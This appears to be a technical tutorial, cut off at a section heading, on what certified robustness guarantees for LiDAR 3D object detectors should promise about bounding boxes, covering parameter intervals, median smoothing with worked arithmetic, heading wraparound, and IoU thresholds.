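# What a certified 3D object detector should guarantee about its bounding boxes

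## What a 3D detector outputs and what a certificate promises

A 3D object detector uses sensor data to find the objects in a scene and draw a three-dimensional box around each one. Self-driving cars rely on these detectors to locate other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The usual sensor is LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever its beams hit. It returns a point cloud, which is a set of points that each have three coordinates and often a value for the strength of the reflection. Some detectors also take camera images.

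Current detectors are neural networks, and small, well-chosen changes to the input can make them miss a car or put its box in the wrong place. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked two recent LiDAR detectors and two older ones, and found the recent ones just as vulnerable. The damage varied a lot with the kind of attack. For CenterPoint, one of the older detectors, shifting point coordinates cut average precision (the standard accuracy score in detection) on cars by 65.5% on the nuScenes driving dataset. Dropping points cut it by 15.1%, and adding points cut it by 3.9%.

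Experiments of this sort cover only the attacks that somebody ran. A robustness certificate is a proof that a detector's output stays acceptable under every input change of a stated kind. The proof requires a specification, which defines "acceptable" as an exact property of the output. For a list of boxes, there are several reasonable specifications, and an output can satisfy one and violate another.

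### From a point cloud to a list of boxes

Point clouds are hard to feed into a standard neural network because they have no fixed size or natural order, so many detectors first divide the scene into a grid. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes two kinds of grid cell. Voxels are small cubes, and pillars are vertical columns that span the full height of the scene. The network summarizes the points in each cell as a vector, combines neighboring cells over several layers, and then proposes boxes.

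A 3D detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects. A common design places anchors, which are template boxes of a typical size, at every position in a grid, and the network computes corrections to each. It scales the template's length $l_a$ exponentially, $l = l_a e^{\Delta l}$, so an output of $\Delta l = 0.1$ stretches a 4 m template to 4.42 m. Corrections to position and heading are additive. The car detector in *TANet* (2019) places anchors in two orientations at each cell of a 440 by 500 grid, which makes 440,000 candidate boxes for a stretch of road that might hold ten cars.

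The detector filters these candidates in two steps. Each candidate has a confidence score between 0 and 1, the network's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object, and the detector first deletes every candidate that scores below a threshold. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes as a loop: output the highest-scoring box, delete the remaining boxes that overlap it strongly, and repeat until no candidates are left.

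A 3D object detector outputs a list of boxes whose length depends on the input and whose order carries no meaning. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which certifies detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data, writes the detector as a function whose output has $n$ entries, where $n$ varies. Suppose a detector returns seven boxes on the clean input (the unperturbed scan) and eight on a perturbed copy. Nothing in the two lists shows which boxes correspond, so comparing them requires a matching rule. Detectors that don't use suppression also need one. Transformer-based detectors, which Gammelli and colleagues also cover, use a fixed number of learned queries, but each query yields either a box or "no object", so the number of boxes still changes from one input to the next.

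### Seven numbers per box

Each entry in the list has three parts: a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and the confidence score. The box itself is seven numbers,

$$b = (x, y, z, l, w, h, \theta).$$

The first three numbers locate the box's center. Length, width and height give its extent, and $\theta$ is its heading, or yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis. There is no number for pitch or roll, so every box stands upright. All the worked examples below use the same car, which is 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high, with a volume of 12 m³.

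The standard way to compare two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b_1, b_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(b_1 \cap b_2)}{\mathrm{Vol}(b_1 \cup b_2)}.$$

If a copy of the car's box sits 0.5 m further forward, the two boxes share a block 3.5 m long (10.5 m³) and together cover a block 4.5 m long (13.5 m³). Width and height cancel, so the IoU is 3.5/4.5 = 0.78. Benchmarks typically count a prediction as correct when its IoU with the true box (the one that a human labeler or a simulator supplies) reaches 0.5 or 0.7, so a prediction that misplaces this car by half a meter still counts as correct. Driving applications often use a bird's-eye-view version of IoU, which compares only the footprints on the ground and also gives 0.78 here.

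### The form of a certificate

Write $x$ for the clean input, $D$ for the detector, $S(x)$ for the perturbation set, meaning the collection of changed inputs that the certificate covers, and $\varphi$ for the specification. A certificate then proves one sentence:

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x), \quad D(x') \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

The claim is false if even one $x'$ in the set produces a bad output, however rare that $x'$ is. It also covers only one input, so the next scan needs its own proof.

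For a classifier, which gives one label to the whole input, $\varphi$ is easy to write. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, call a classifier $f$ robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$. A label either changes or it doesn't. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, prove exactly this for point clouds that show a single object. On ModelNet40, a standard collection of shapes, their method gives the correct label, and provably keeps it, for 79% of test clouds when an attacker may change up to 50 points. One can argue about whether 50 points is enough, but there is little to argue about in what the certificate means. (It does mean less than people sometimes assume. As Brau and colleagues point out, it shows that a prediction is stable, and a classifier that is confidently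 wrong at $x$ will provably stay wrong nearby.)

The same specification fails for boxes because their seven numbers come from a continuous computation. If the LiDAR points move by a millimeter, the numbers will usually change too, perhaps only in the fourth decimal. Practically no useful detector satisfies $D(x') = D(x)$ on any perturbation set worth certifying. Some of these changes are larger than rounding. LiDAR beams hit the surface of a car, while the center of its box lies inside. *Rethinking the Encoding and Annotating of 3D Bounding Box* (2025) argues that centers often fall where there are few points or none, and that boxes in this format are sensitive to errors in heading and vertical position. A heading error of 1° moves the front of the example car sideways by 2 m × sin 1°, about 3.5 cm.

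So a specification for boxes needs a tolerance, which means a quantity to measure and a limit on it. Brau and colleagues' informal definition of robustness lets the outcome change within some tolerance. That tolerance hardly matters for a classifier, but setting it is most of the problem for a detector, because half a meter of error is harmless for a car far ahead in another lane but not in a parking garage.

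A tolerance on the box numbers also doesn't prevent sudden jumps. If the threshold is 0.3, a perturbation that lowers a box's score from 0.31 to 0.29 removes the box. If two overlapping candidates score 0.80 and 0.79 and a perturbation swaps their order, suppression deletes the box it used to keep, and the reported position jumps to that of the other candidate. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) lists IoU matching, suppression and the regression of box coordinates as reasons why guarantees familiar from classifiers are hard to get for detectors, and describes certified defenses for detection as still at an early stage. Its camera-based detector limits, by construction, how fast the class outputs can change with the input, but leaves the part that computes box coordinates unconstrained.

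### Which input changes count

The simplest perturbation set for LiDAR lets every point move a little. The usual limit is $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, where the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared displacements. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 m, an attacker may move one point by half a meter, or 10,000 points by 5 mm each. Another kind of set limits how many points the attacker changes but lets those points go anywhere. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) measures the distance between a cloud $P$ and its perturbed version $P'$ as $\max(|P|, |P'|) - |P \cap P'|$, the smallest number of points an attacker must add, delete or modify to turn $P$ into $P'$.

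A third kind of change is physical motion of an object. Huang and colleagues rotate the car in front or shift it along the road. A single angle or distance describes this motion, but the motion can alter a large share of the points and pixels on the car, making the $\ell_2$ norm of the difference large. The true box also moves with the car, whereas it stays in place when an attacker only tampers with points. A proof for one of these sets does not carry over to the others (a bound on small moves does not cover a single added point), and the CenterPoint figures above suggest that the difference matters in practice.

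### Two ways to prove it

Bound propagation replaces the input with intervals and computes, layer by layer, intervals that contain every output the network can give on the perturbation set. If a neuron computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 1 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.5 and 0.6, its output lies between 1.4 and 1.7. If everything inside the final intervals satisfies the specification, the proof is complete and not probabilistic. But plain intervals don't capture how quantities depend on each other. For example, $a - a$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.1 to 0.1, and over many layers such errors can accumulate until the bounds are useless. Better tools use linear bounds instead of plain intervals and split the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN does both, and it placed first among the verifiers compared by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International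 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Exact verification of networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, is NP-complete, so network size remains the limit, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. For object detection, *VerifIoU* (2024) propagates intervals through to the IoU of a single box around a runway and leaves non-maximum suppression for future work.

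Randomized smoothing ignores the inside of the network altogether. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network (the base classifier or base detector) on each copy, and combines the answers. For a classifier the combination is a vote. If an attacker shifts the input by a small $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same $\delta$, and the old and new clouds overlap so heavily that no label's share of the vote can change much. The certified radius, in the form that appears in *Position* (2025), is

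$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on the winner's share, $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With shares of 90% and 10% and $\sigma$ = 0.1 m, the label cannot change under any perturbation with a norm below 12.8 cm. Box coordinates cannot vote, so Chiang and colleagues take the median of each one over the noisy copies and bound how far that median can move. Their proof treats the whole pipeline, suppression included, as a black box.

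This generality has drawbacks. The certificate covers only the smoothed detector, which combines the noisy runs, and not the base detector on its own. Every scan needs many runs, although the method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reportedly makes certification of image classifiers almost ten times faster. The vote shares are also estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues interpret an error probability of 0.001 as an average of one false guarantee per thousand classifications, and a LiDAR that scans ten times a second produces a thousand scans in 100 seconds.

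Gaussian noise also leaves the number of points unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues note, it can only be used to certify against moved points. To cover added and deleted points, they vote over random subsets of the cloud instead of adding noise. Zhang and colleagues use a hash function to split the cloud into fixed groups, which makes the guarantee deterministic. Both methods output a label for the whole cloud but no boxes.

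### Four candidate guarantees

The candidates for $\varphi$ are different requirements on a box after the perturbation. One is a bound on the box's parameters, for example that the center stays within 0.6 m and the heading within 5° of a reference box. Another is a minimum overlap with that reference, such as an IoU of at least 0.7. A third is existence, which looks weaker and means that the detector must still find an object after the perturbation if it finds that object on the clean input. The fourth is containment, which means that the predicted box, with any stated safety buffer, must cover the whole true box.

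Researchers already measure versions of several of these without proofs. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how sensitive seven 3D detectors are to corrupted points by tracking changes in confidence, bird's-eye-view overlap and unmatched detections. Chandorkar and colleagues measure errors in position, size and heading separately, arguing that a high IoU can hide any of them. A box can also satisfy three of the four and fail the other. Suppose the example car's predicted box is 0.5 m too far forward but otherwise correct, and we compare it with the true box. The detector has still found the car, the center is within 0.6 m, and the IoU of 0.78 is above 0.7. But without a buffer, containment fails because the last half meter of the car sticks out behind the box.

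## Bounding the center, size and heading of each box

The most direct specification puts an interval around each of a box's seven numbers. If $b_i(x')$ is the $i$-th parameter of the car's box on input $x'$, the certificate proves

$$a_i \le b_i(x') \le c_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 7 \text{ and every } x' \in S(x).$$

For the example car, driving straight ahead of the sensor, the certificate might guarantee that the box's center is between 19.7 and 20.4 m away, its length is between 3.8 and 4.2 m, and its heading is within 5° of the road's direction. The formula assumes we know which box on $x'$ belongs to the car. Chiang and colleagues determine this by assigning detections to fixed slots in an output vector, which has its own problems. For now, we assume the right box is known.

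Such a certificate is both human-readable and usable by a program. An interval in meters shows how far off the box may be and in which direction, while an overlap score shows neither. A box shifted 0.5 m forward has an IoU of 0.78 with the original, and so does one shifted 0.5 m back. But the vehicle behind has half a meter less room than the detector reports in the first case and half a meter more in the second.

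Intervals also let whoever uses the box choose the tolerance. The rear face of the example car lies half a length behind its center so, by the intervals above, it is between 19.7 − 2.1 = 17.6 m and 20.4 − 1.9 = 18.5 m away. A braking controller can plan for 17.6 m. Parking software can compute something else from the same intervals, and neither needs a new certificate.

Bound propagation produces such intervals directly, but only for small networks. For large detectors, the main tool is median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues introduced for this purpose.

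### Why averaging gives weak bounds

Randomized smoothing needs some way to combine the outputs from many noisy copies of the scan, and for numbers the obvious choice is the mean. Take one parameter, say the forward coordinate of the center, and write $f(x)$ for the value that the base detector gives. The smoothed value is $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+G)]$, where $G$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input coordinate. If $f$ always lies between $A$ and $B$, then every perturbation $\delta$ with norm at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies

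$$A + (B-A)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) \le g(x+\delta) \le A + (B-A)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $m = (g(x)-A)/(B-A)$ is the position of the clean mean within the range.

Chiang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ = 0.36 and $\sigma$ = 0.25 in their image experiments, a ratio of 1.44. Suppose a LiDAR detector reports cars from 0 to 80 m ahead and the mean for one car is 40 m. At that ratio, the formula only guarantees that the smoothed coordinate stays between 6 and 74 m. The formula uses only the mean and the range, so the bounds are just as wide when every noisy run puts the car within 10 cm of 40 m. A detector that outputs 0 m in half the runs and 80 m in the other half has the same mean, but a small perturbation could make one answer more common and shift that mean.

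The bound is also loosest in the middle of the range and tightest near its ends, for reasons unrelated to the car. A mean can also combine boxes for different objects. If half of the runs put the box on one car and half on its neighbor, the average box sits in the gap between them.

Newer bounds for the mean are much better than this. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, replace the range with the variance of the noisy outputs. If the outputs have standard deviation $s$, their result limits the shift of the mean to

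$$s\sqrt{e^{\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2} - 1},$$

which is 2.64$s$ at a ratio of 1.44. They tighten it further by measuring the gradient of the smoothed function, and for an exactly linear $f$ the limit falls to 1.44$s$. They tested this on predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, not on detectors.

The table applies the bounds to a car 40 m away, for which the detector's noisy outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The last column adds a rare failure. All values assume that the output distribution is known exactly, and the last row uses the lemma that follows.

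| Guarantee on the smoothed coordinate | Normal outputs | Same, but 1 run in 1,000 lands 30 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, using the range of 0 to 80 m | ±34 m | ±34 m |
| Mean, using the variance | ±0.26 m | ±2.5 m |
| Median | ±0.14 m | ±0.14 m |

The smoothed mean can be useful, but one bad run in a thousand is enough to make it badly wrong, and detectors do occasionally put a box in a completely different place. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) compare the mean and median by their breakdown points, the share of values that someone must alter to move a statistic arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is 0 for the mean and 50% for the median.

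### The median under a perturbation

Define $h_p(x)$ as the $p$-th percentile of the noisy outputs:

$$h_p(x) = \inf\{\,y : \Pr[f(x+G) \le y] \ge p\,\}.$$

The smoothed detector outputs the median, $h_{0.5}(x)$. The lemma of Chiang and colleagues gives, for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$,

$$h_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x).$$

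At a ratio of 1.44, the two ends are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Both come from noisy runs on the clean scan, without a search over perturbations. If 7.5% of the runs put the car's center closer than 19.8 m and 7.5% put it beyond 20.3 m, the smoothed center stays between these values under every allowed perturbation.

The proof borrows one fact from classification. Take any yes-or-no event that depends on the noisy input, and let $q$ be its probability when the noise is centered on $x$. When the noise is centered on $x+\delta$ instead, the probability is still at least

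$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \varepsilon/\sigma\right).$$

The worst case is an event with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, which occurs when the noise along $\delta$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$. Moving the center of the noise by $\varepsilon$ toward that boundary lowers the event's probability to exactly this value. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, shows that no other event with the same initial probability can become less likely than this one after the shift.

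Now let $t$ be the 92.5th percentile of the noisy outputs on the clean scan, and consider the event that the output is at most $t$. Its probability around $x$ is at least 0.925, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.925)$ = 1.44. Around $x+\delta$ its probability is therefore at least $\Phi(1.44 - 1.44) = \Phi(0) = 0.5$. At least half of the noisy outputs on the perturbed scan are no larger than $t$, and so their median is no larger than $t$ either. The same argument applied to $-f$ gives the lower end, which completes the proof. (Ties can occur if the outputs take only a few distinct values. Chiang and colleagues handle them with slightly different definitions of the percentile at the two ends.)

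The interval is narrower when the outputs vary less across the noisy runs. More noise pulls the two percentiles toward the median but also spreads the outputs. If $f$ is roughly linear near $x$, these effects cancel, because the spread is proportional to $\sigma$ and the half-width of the interval is therefore proportional to $\sigma \cdot \varepsilon/\sigma = \varepsilon$. Making the outputs more consistent at a given noise level is more useful than changing the noise level. Chiang and colleagues do this by putting a denoiser in front of the detector, which the proof permits because it holds for any function of the noisy input.

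On a point cloud, the noise has to be large compared with the attack. If the same settings are read in meters and the attacker spreads $\varepsilon$ = 0.36 m evenly over 1,000 points on the car, each point moves by 0.36/√1000 m, or about 1.1 cm. To certify against that, the detector has to find a 2 m wide car with random noise of 25 cm along each axis of every point.

### Estimating percentiles from a finite number of runs

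Nobody knows the percentiles exactly, so the certificate has to estimate them and err on the safe side. Run the detector on $n$ noisy copies and sort the outputs as $K_1 \le K_2 \le \dots \le K_n$. We want a $K_j$ that is almost certainly no smaller than the true 92.5th percentile $t$. It can be smaller only if at least $j$ outputs fall below $t$. Each output does so with a probability of at most $\bar p$ = 0.925, and so

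$$\Pr[K_j \ge t] \;\ge\; \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \bar p^{\,i} (1-\bar p)^{n-i}.$$

The certificate uses the smallest $j$ for which this sum reaches the desired confidence. (The sum that Chiang and colleagues print runs from 1 to $j$, which appears to be off by one. Taking the next output up corrects it.)

They use 2,000 runs and set the confidence at 99.999% for each end of the interval. By the binomial formula, $K_j$ is then roughly the 1,900th smallest output, so the certificate uses the 95th percentile of the sample, while the lemma requires the 92.5th. For normally distributed outputs, this margin makes the interval about 14% wider.

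A finite sample also limits how large a perturbation can be certified, however good the detector is. The largest of 2,000 outputs is a safe upper bound only for percentiles up to about 99.4%, which corresponds to $\varepsilon$ = 2.5$\sigma$. With $\sigma$ = 0.25, perturbations with a norm above about 0.63 cannot be certified.

A full box has seven parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, which makes 14 limits. Each limit fails with a probability of at most 0.001%. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual probabilities (the union bound), so all 14 hold together with a confidence of at least 99.986%. The union bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, which matters because all the intervals are computed from the same 2,000 runs. For ten cars in one scan, the probability that any limit fails is at most 0.14%.

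The lemma bounds the exact median on the perturbed scan, but a deployed detector reports the median of a sample, which adds another source of error. With 2,000 runs, the sample median lies between the true 45.2nd and 54.8th percentiles with about the same confidence as before. Applying the lemma to these percentiles instead of the median gives bounds at the 5.9th and 94.1st percentiles of the clean outputs, rather than the 7.5th and 92.5th. This widens the bounds only slightly, but a certificate for the box that a car acts on should account for this sampling error.

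### Replaced and added points

The proof uses Gaussian noise only to limit how far the probability of an event can fall. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes smoothing certificates as lower and upper limits that depend on the clean probability and the perturbation set but not on the model. Any kind of randomness with such a limit gives its own version of the lemma. If every event with clean probability $\bar p$ keeps a probability of at least one half under perturbation, the median stays between the clean percentiles $1-\bar p$ and $\bar p$.

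Hammoudeh and Lowd proved a similar result for data poisoning, where the attacker changes the training examples instead of the input. They train many submodels, take the median of their predictions, and reduce the problem of bounding this median to certifying a majority vote on whether the prediction is below a limit. Suppose five submodels predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the limit is 5.4. Four predictions are below the limit, and the median stays below it as long as at least three are. The attacker can therefore corrupt any one submodel without pushing the median above the limit. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that the same reduction works for other voting classifiers, and applies it to attacks that change a limited number of input features.

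For LiDAR, the useful case is the random subsampling of Liu and colleagues, because it also covers points that an attacker adds or deletes. They certify labels only, so the following bound on box parameters is a derivation from their argument and not a result of theirs. Let the cloud have 200 points, let each run keep 20 of them at random, and let the attacker replace 5. The probability that a run contains none of the replaced points is

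$$\frac{\binom{195}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}} = \frac{180\cdot179\cdot178\cdot177\cdot176}{200\cdot199\cdot198\cdot197\cdot196} \approx 0.587.$$

The runs that avoid these points look the same on both clouds, so they contribute equally to the probability of any event. Only the other runs, a share of 1 − 0.587 = 0.413, can change that probability. An event with a clean probability of 0.913 therefore still has a probability of at least 0.5 on the attacked cloud, and the smoothed parameter stays between the 8.7th and 91.3rd percentiles of the clean outputs. If the attacker adds five points and replaces none, the shift is at most 0.405 and the bounds are the 9.5th and 90.5th percentiles. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the same arithmetic for classifiers that mask random parts of the input, where the label is safe if its vote share minus the possible shift is still above one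 half.

With six replaced points, the shift is 0.473 and the percentiles are 2.7% and 97.3%, but with seven, the shift exceeds one half and there is no bound. A larger cloud doesn't raise this limit if each run still keeps a tenth of the points, because the probability of avoiding $r$ replaced points is then about $0.9^r$ whether the scan has 200 points or 100,000. To tolerate 100 replaced points, each run can keep only about 0.7% of the scan.

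Classifiers can work with such sparse clouds. Liu and colleagues keep 16 points per cloud and certify an accuracy of 69.7% on ModelNet40 when an attacker may modify 30 points. But a detector has to find where the car ends, not just name its shape. If a run keeps only a handful of points from the side of a car, those points probably don't include the bumpers, and the predicted length will vary a lot from run to run. The percentiles may then be too far apart to be useful.

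### Headings lie on a circle

Percentiles require outputs that run from low to high. Headings don't have such an order, because 180° and −180° are the same direction. Suppose the example car drives toward the sensor with a heading of 180°, and every noisy run gets this right to within 2°. About half of the runs report values such as 179°, and the other half report values such as −179°. The 7.5th percentile is then close to −180° and the 92.5th close to 180°, so the certificate allows nearly every heading, although the runs hardly disagree. (The mean is even worse. It comes out near 0°, which points the car the wrong way.)

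Huang and colleagues, who extend median smoothing to physical motion of the car, treat the heading like any other coordinate on a scale from 0° to 360°. This moves the jump to 0° but doesn't remove it. The smoothed detector can't keep the jump directly behind the car by measuring headings relative to the clean box, because it must compute its output from the scan it receives and has no access to the clean heading when that scan is perturbed. Placing the jump at a fixed direction would work, for example at right angles to the road on a map, as long as few cars point that way.

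A cleaner solution is to smooth the sine and cosine of the heading separately and then recover the angle, because both change continuously all the way around the circle. If the certificate keeps the sine within ±0.1 and the cosine between 0.9 and 1, the heading stays within about ±6.3°, the angle whose tangent is 0.1/0.9. On the unit circle, a sine of 0.1 would mean only 5.7°. The bound is 0.6° wider because the two medians may come from different runs, so their squares need not add up to 1. The method fails if both intervals contain zero, since every direction is then possible.

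*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) needs no order. Its smoothed output is the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, under whatever distance suits the problem. Let $R$ be the radius around the clean center that still captures more than half of the outputs after any allowed perturbation. At a ratio of 1.44, a radius that captures slightly more than 92.5% of the clean outputs is enough. The ball around the new center also contains at least half of the outputs, so the two balls share at least one output and, by the triangle inequality, their centers are at most $2R$ apart. The practical algorithm approximates the smallest ball and certifies $3R$, with a margin for sampling error on the perturbed input as well.

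If the distance between two headings were the shorter arc between them, this method would have no jump anywhere. If slightly more than 92.5% of the noisy headings lie within 2° of the center, the heading could change by at most 4°, or 6° with the practical algorithm. However, the bound is looser than with median smoothing. For normally distributed headings that stay away from the jump, 2$R$ is about two and a half times the half-width that median smoothing gives.

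None of these methods helps when the detector confuses the front of a car with its back. The two can look alike in a sparse scan, and some noisy runs may report a heading of −170° for a car at 10°. These flips don't affect the interval until they exceed 7.5% of the runs. Its lower end then jumps to about −170°, and the certificate allows a change of 180°. With 2,000 runs and the sampling margin from above, this already happens at about 5%. Bounding the sine and cosine instead fails at the same threshold, because the interval for the cosine then reaches from nearly −1 to nearly 1.

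A box turned by 180° fills exactly the same space, so a certificate for collision checks can smooth the sine and cosine of twice the heading angle, which are the same for both directions. Predicting where the car will drive next also requires telling front from back, a yes-or-no question that an ordinary vote over the noisy runs can certify separately.

### Combinations that never occur

Seven separate intervals allow every combination of their values, including many boxes that the detector may never output. LiDAR usually captures the rear of a car ahead much better than its front. Suppose every noisy run puts the rear face exactly 18 m away, but the length varies from 3.6 to 4.4 m between runs. The center then varies from 19.8 to 20.2 m. Taken alone, these two intervals also allow a near center with a long car and a far center with a short one. The rear face could then be anywhere from 17.6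 to 18.4 m away, even though every run puts it at 18 m.

Length and width can cause the same problem. A box 4 m long and 2 m wide with a heading of 0° occupies the same space as one 2 m long and 4 m wide with a heading of 90°. If enough runs give each description, the intervals allow a car 4 m long and 4 m wide.

This objection is correct about computing with the intervals afterwards, but median smoothing doesn't require that. The distance to the rear face is also a number that the detector determines from the scan, so one can calculate it in every noisy run and apply the lemma to the results. In the example, all runs give 18 m, so the certified interval has zero width. Calculating the distance to the nearest face of a turned box takes some trigonometry, but the proof doesn't depend on how the distance is calculated.

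Other papers have already smoothed quantities unrelated to boxes. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) takes the median of an image-quality score, and *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses the same bounds for a network that chooses how much noise to add to each image. A detector can bound another quantity with almost no extra computation, because the same noisy runs supply it. Bounding it on both sides raises the total failure probability for the box from 0.014% to 0.016%, though a braking controller needs only the lower bound.

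Direct smoothing requires someone to decide in advance which quantities matter, which gives up part of the original argument for intervals. The results can also contradict each other slightly, because the median of a difference need not equal the difference of the medians. Suppose three runs give centers at 20.0, 20.3 and 20.4 m and lengths of 4.0, 4.8 and 4.2 m. The rear faces are then at 18.0, 17.9 and 18.3 m, with a median of 18.0 m. But the median center is 20.3 m and the median length is 4.2 m, which put the rear at 18.2 m. Both numbers come with valid certificates, so engineers have to specify which one the controller uses. It seems best to publish the seven intervals for general use and add a few directly smoothed distances for the decisions that engineers can foresee.

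### Detectors with a built-in limit

All of this takes thousands of runs per scan, whereas a Lipschitz-limited network needs only one. Its designers constrain the layers so that the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input. If a detector computed the center's forward coordinate with $L$ = 1, an attack with a norm of 0.36 m could move it by at most 0.36 m. This guarantee would be certain because it involves no sampling. For detectors that use anchors, the anchor formula would convert the limit on the network's output into a limit on the box. For example, if the length correction of a 4 m template can change by at most 0.1 in either direction from zero, the length stays between 3.62 and 4.42 m.

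No such detector seems to exist yet. Lébé and colleagues came close with LipSSD, the camera-based detector that limits the Lipschitz constant of its class outputs but not of its box coordinates. They left the coordinates unconstrained because it is an open question how well Lipschitz-limited networks can learn to predict continuous quantities. They also excluded transformer-based detectors. As Brau and colleagues explain, standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input.

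The limit on the rest of the network seems to protect the boxes to some extent. Lébé and colleagues attacked the localization of 2D boxes on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, with image perturbations of norm 1. Average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 70.4% for LipSSD and 27.5% for the same detector without constraints. At norm 3, it was 48.9% for LipSSD and 7.0% for the unconstrained detector. Without an attack, the constraints lowered precision from 79.8% to 76.8% on KITTI and from 78.7% to 56.6% on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. When the team adjusted the training of the class outputs alone, robustness to attacks on localization also changed, which suggests that the features shared by the class and localization outputs are responsible.

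Lébé and colleagues state that LipSSD is not a certified detector. The only earlier Lipschitz-limited detector they found, from 2020, provides no certificates either. Getting intervals from such a design would require constraining the box coordinates as well, then handling the sudden jumps that non-maximum suppression causes.

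## Guaranteeing a minimum overlap with a reference box

An overlap specification replaces the seven intervals with one number. It names a reference box $b_{\text{ref}}$ and a threshold $t$, and the certificate proves

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b(x'), b_{\text{ref}}) \ge t \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x),$$

where $b(x')$ is the car's box on the perturbed scan. The reference can be the clean box or the true box. The examples below use the true box unless they say otherwise.

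The main argument for a single number is that errors in position and size add up, while intervals limit each parameter separately. Suppose the intervals allow an error of 0.4 m forward and 0.15 m sideways. A box at both limits passes with an IoU of 0.71, but one that is 0.41 m too far forward and otherwise perfect fails with an IoU of 0.81. IoU also doesn't depend on how the detector represents a box, so swapping length and width and turning the heading by 90° doesn't change it.

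Benchmarks score detectors by IoU, so an overlap certificate can be converted into a benchmark score. Chiang and colleagues call a box certifiably correct if its IoU with the true box stays above 0.5 under every allowed perturbation. Dividing the number of such boxes by the number of real objects gives a certified recall, and dividing the same number by the largest number of boxes the detector could output gives a certified precision. These two give a certified average precision, which is a lower bound on average precision under any attack within the limit. For YOLOv3, a widely used image detector, average precision on everyday photographs was 48.7% without smoothing and 31.9% with it, and the certified lower bound was 4.2%. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered its recall by only 1.1%, which suggests that the bound is loose, although a stronger attack might have lowered recall further.

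### What a threshold demands

For two boxes with the same size and heading, the overlap follows from the center errors $\Delta_i$ and the extents $e_i$:

$$s = \prod_{i=1}^{3}\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_i|}{e_i}\right), \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{s}{2-s}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of each box that lies inside the other. If the example car's box is off by 0.5 m along its length, 0.25 m along its width and 0.15 m vertically, then $s$ = 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.9 = 0.689 and the IoU is 0.53. Any one of these errors alone would leave the IoU at 0.78 or higher. The IoU seen from above, which ignores the vertical error, is 0.62.

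Errors in size and heading reduce the IoU less. A box that is 10% too large in all three dimensions has an IoU of 0.75, and one that is 10% too small has an IoU of 0.73. A heading error of 10° gives an IoU of 0.83, and an error of 20° gives 0.71.

The next table shows how far the center may be off in one direction if everything else is exact.

| Object and direction of the error | Allowed at IoU 0.5 | Allowed at IoU 0.7 |
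|---|---|---|
| Car, forward | 1.33 m | 0.71 m |
| Car, sideways | 0.67 m | 0.35 m |
| Car, vertical | 0.50 m | 0.26 m |
| Pedestrian 0.6 m wide, sideways | 0.20 m | 0.11 m |

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore stricter for a pedestrian than for a car. A sideways error of 0.3 m reduces the overlap to 0.74 for the car but to 0.33 for the pedestrian.

### From parameter intervals to the worst overlap

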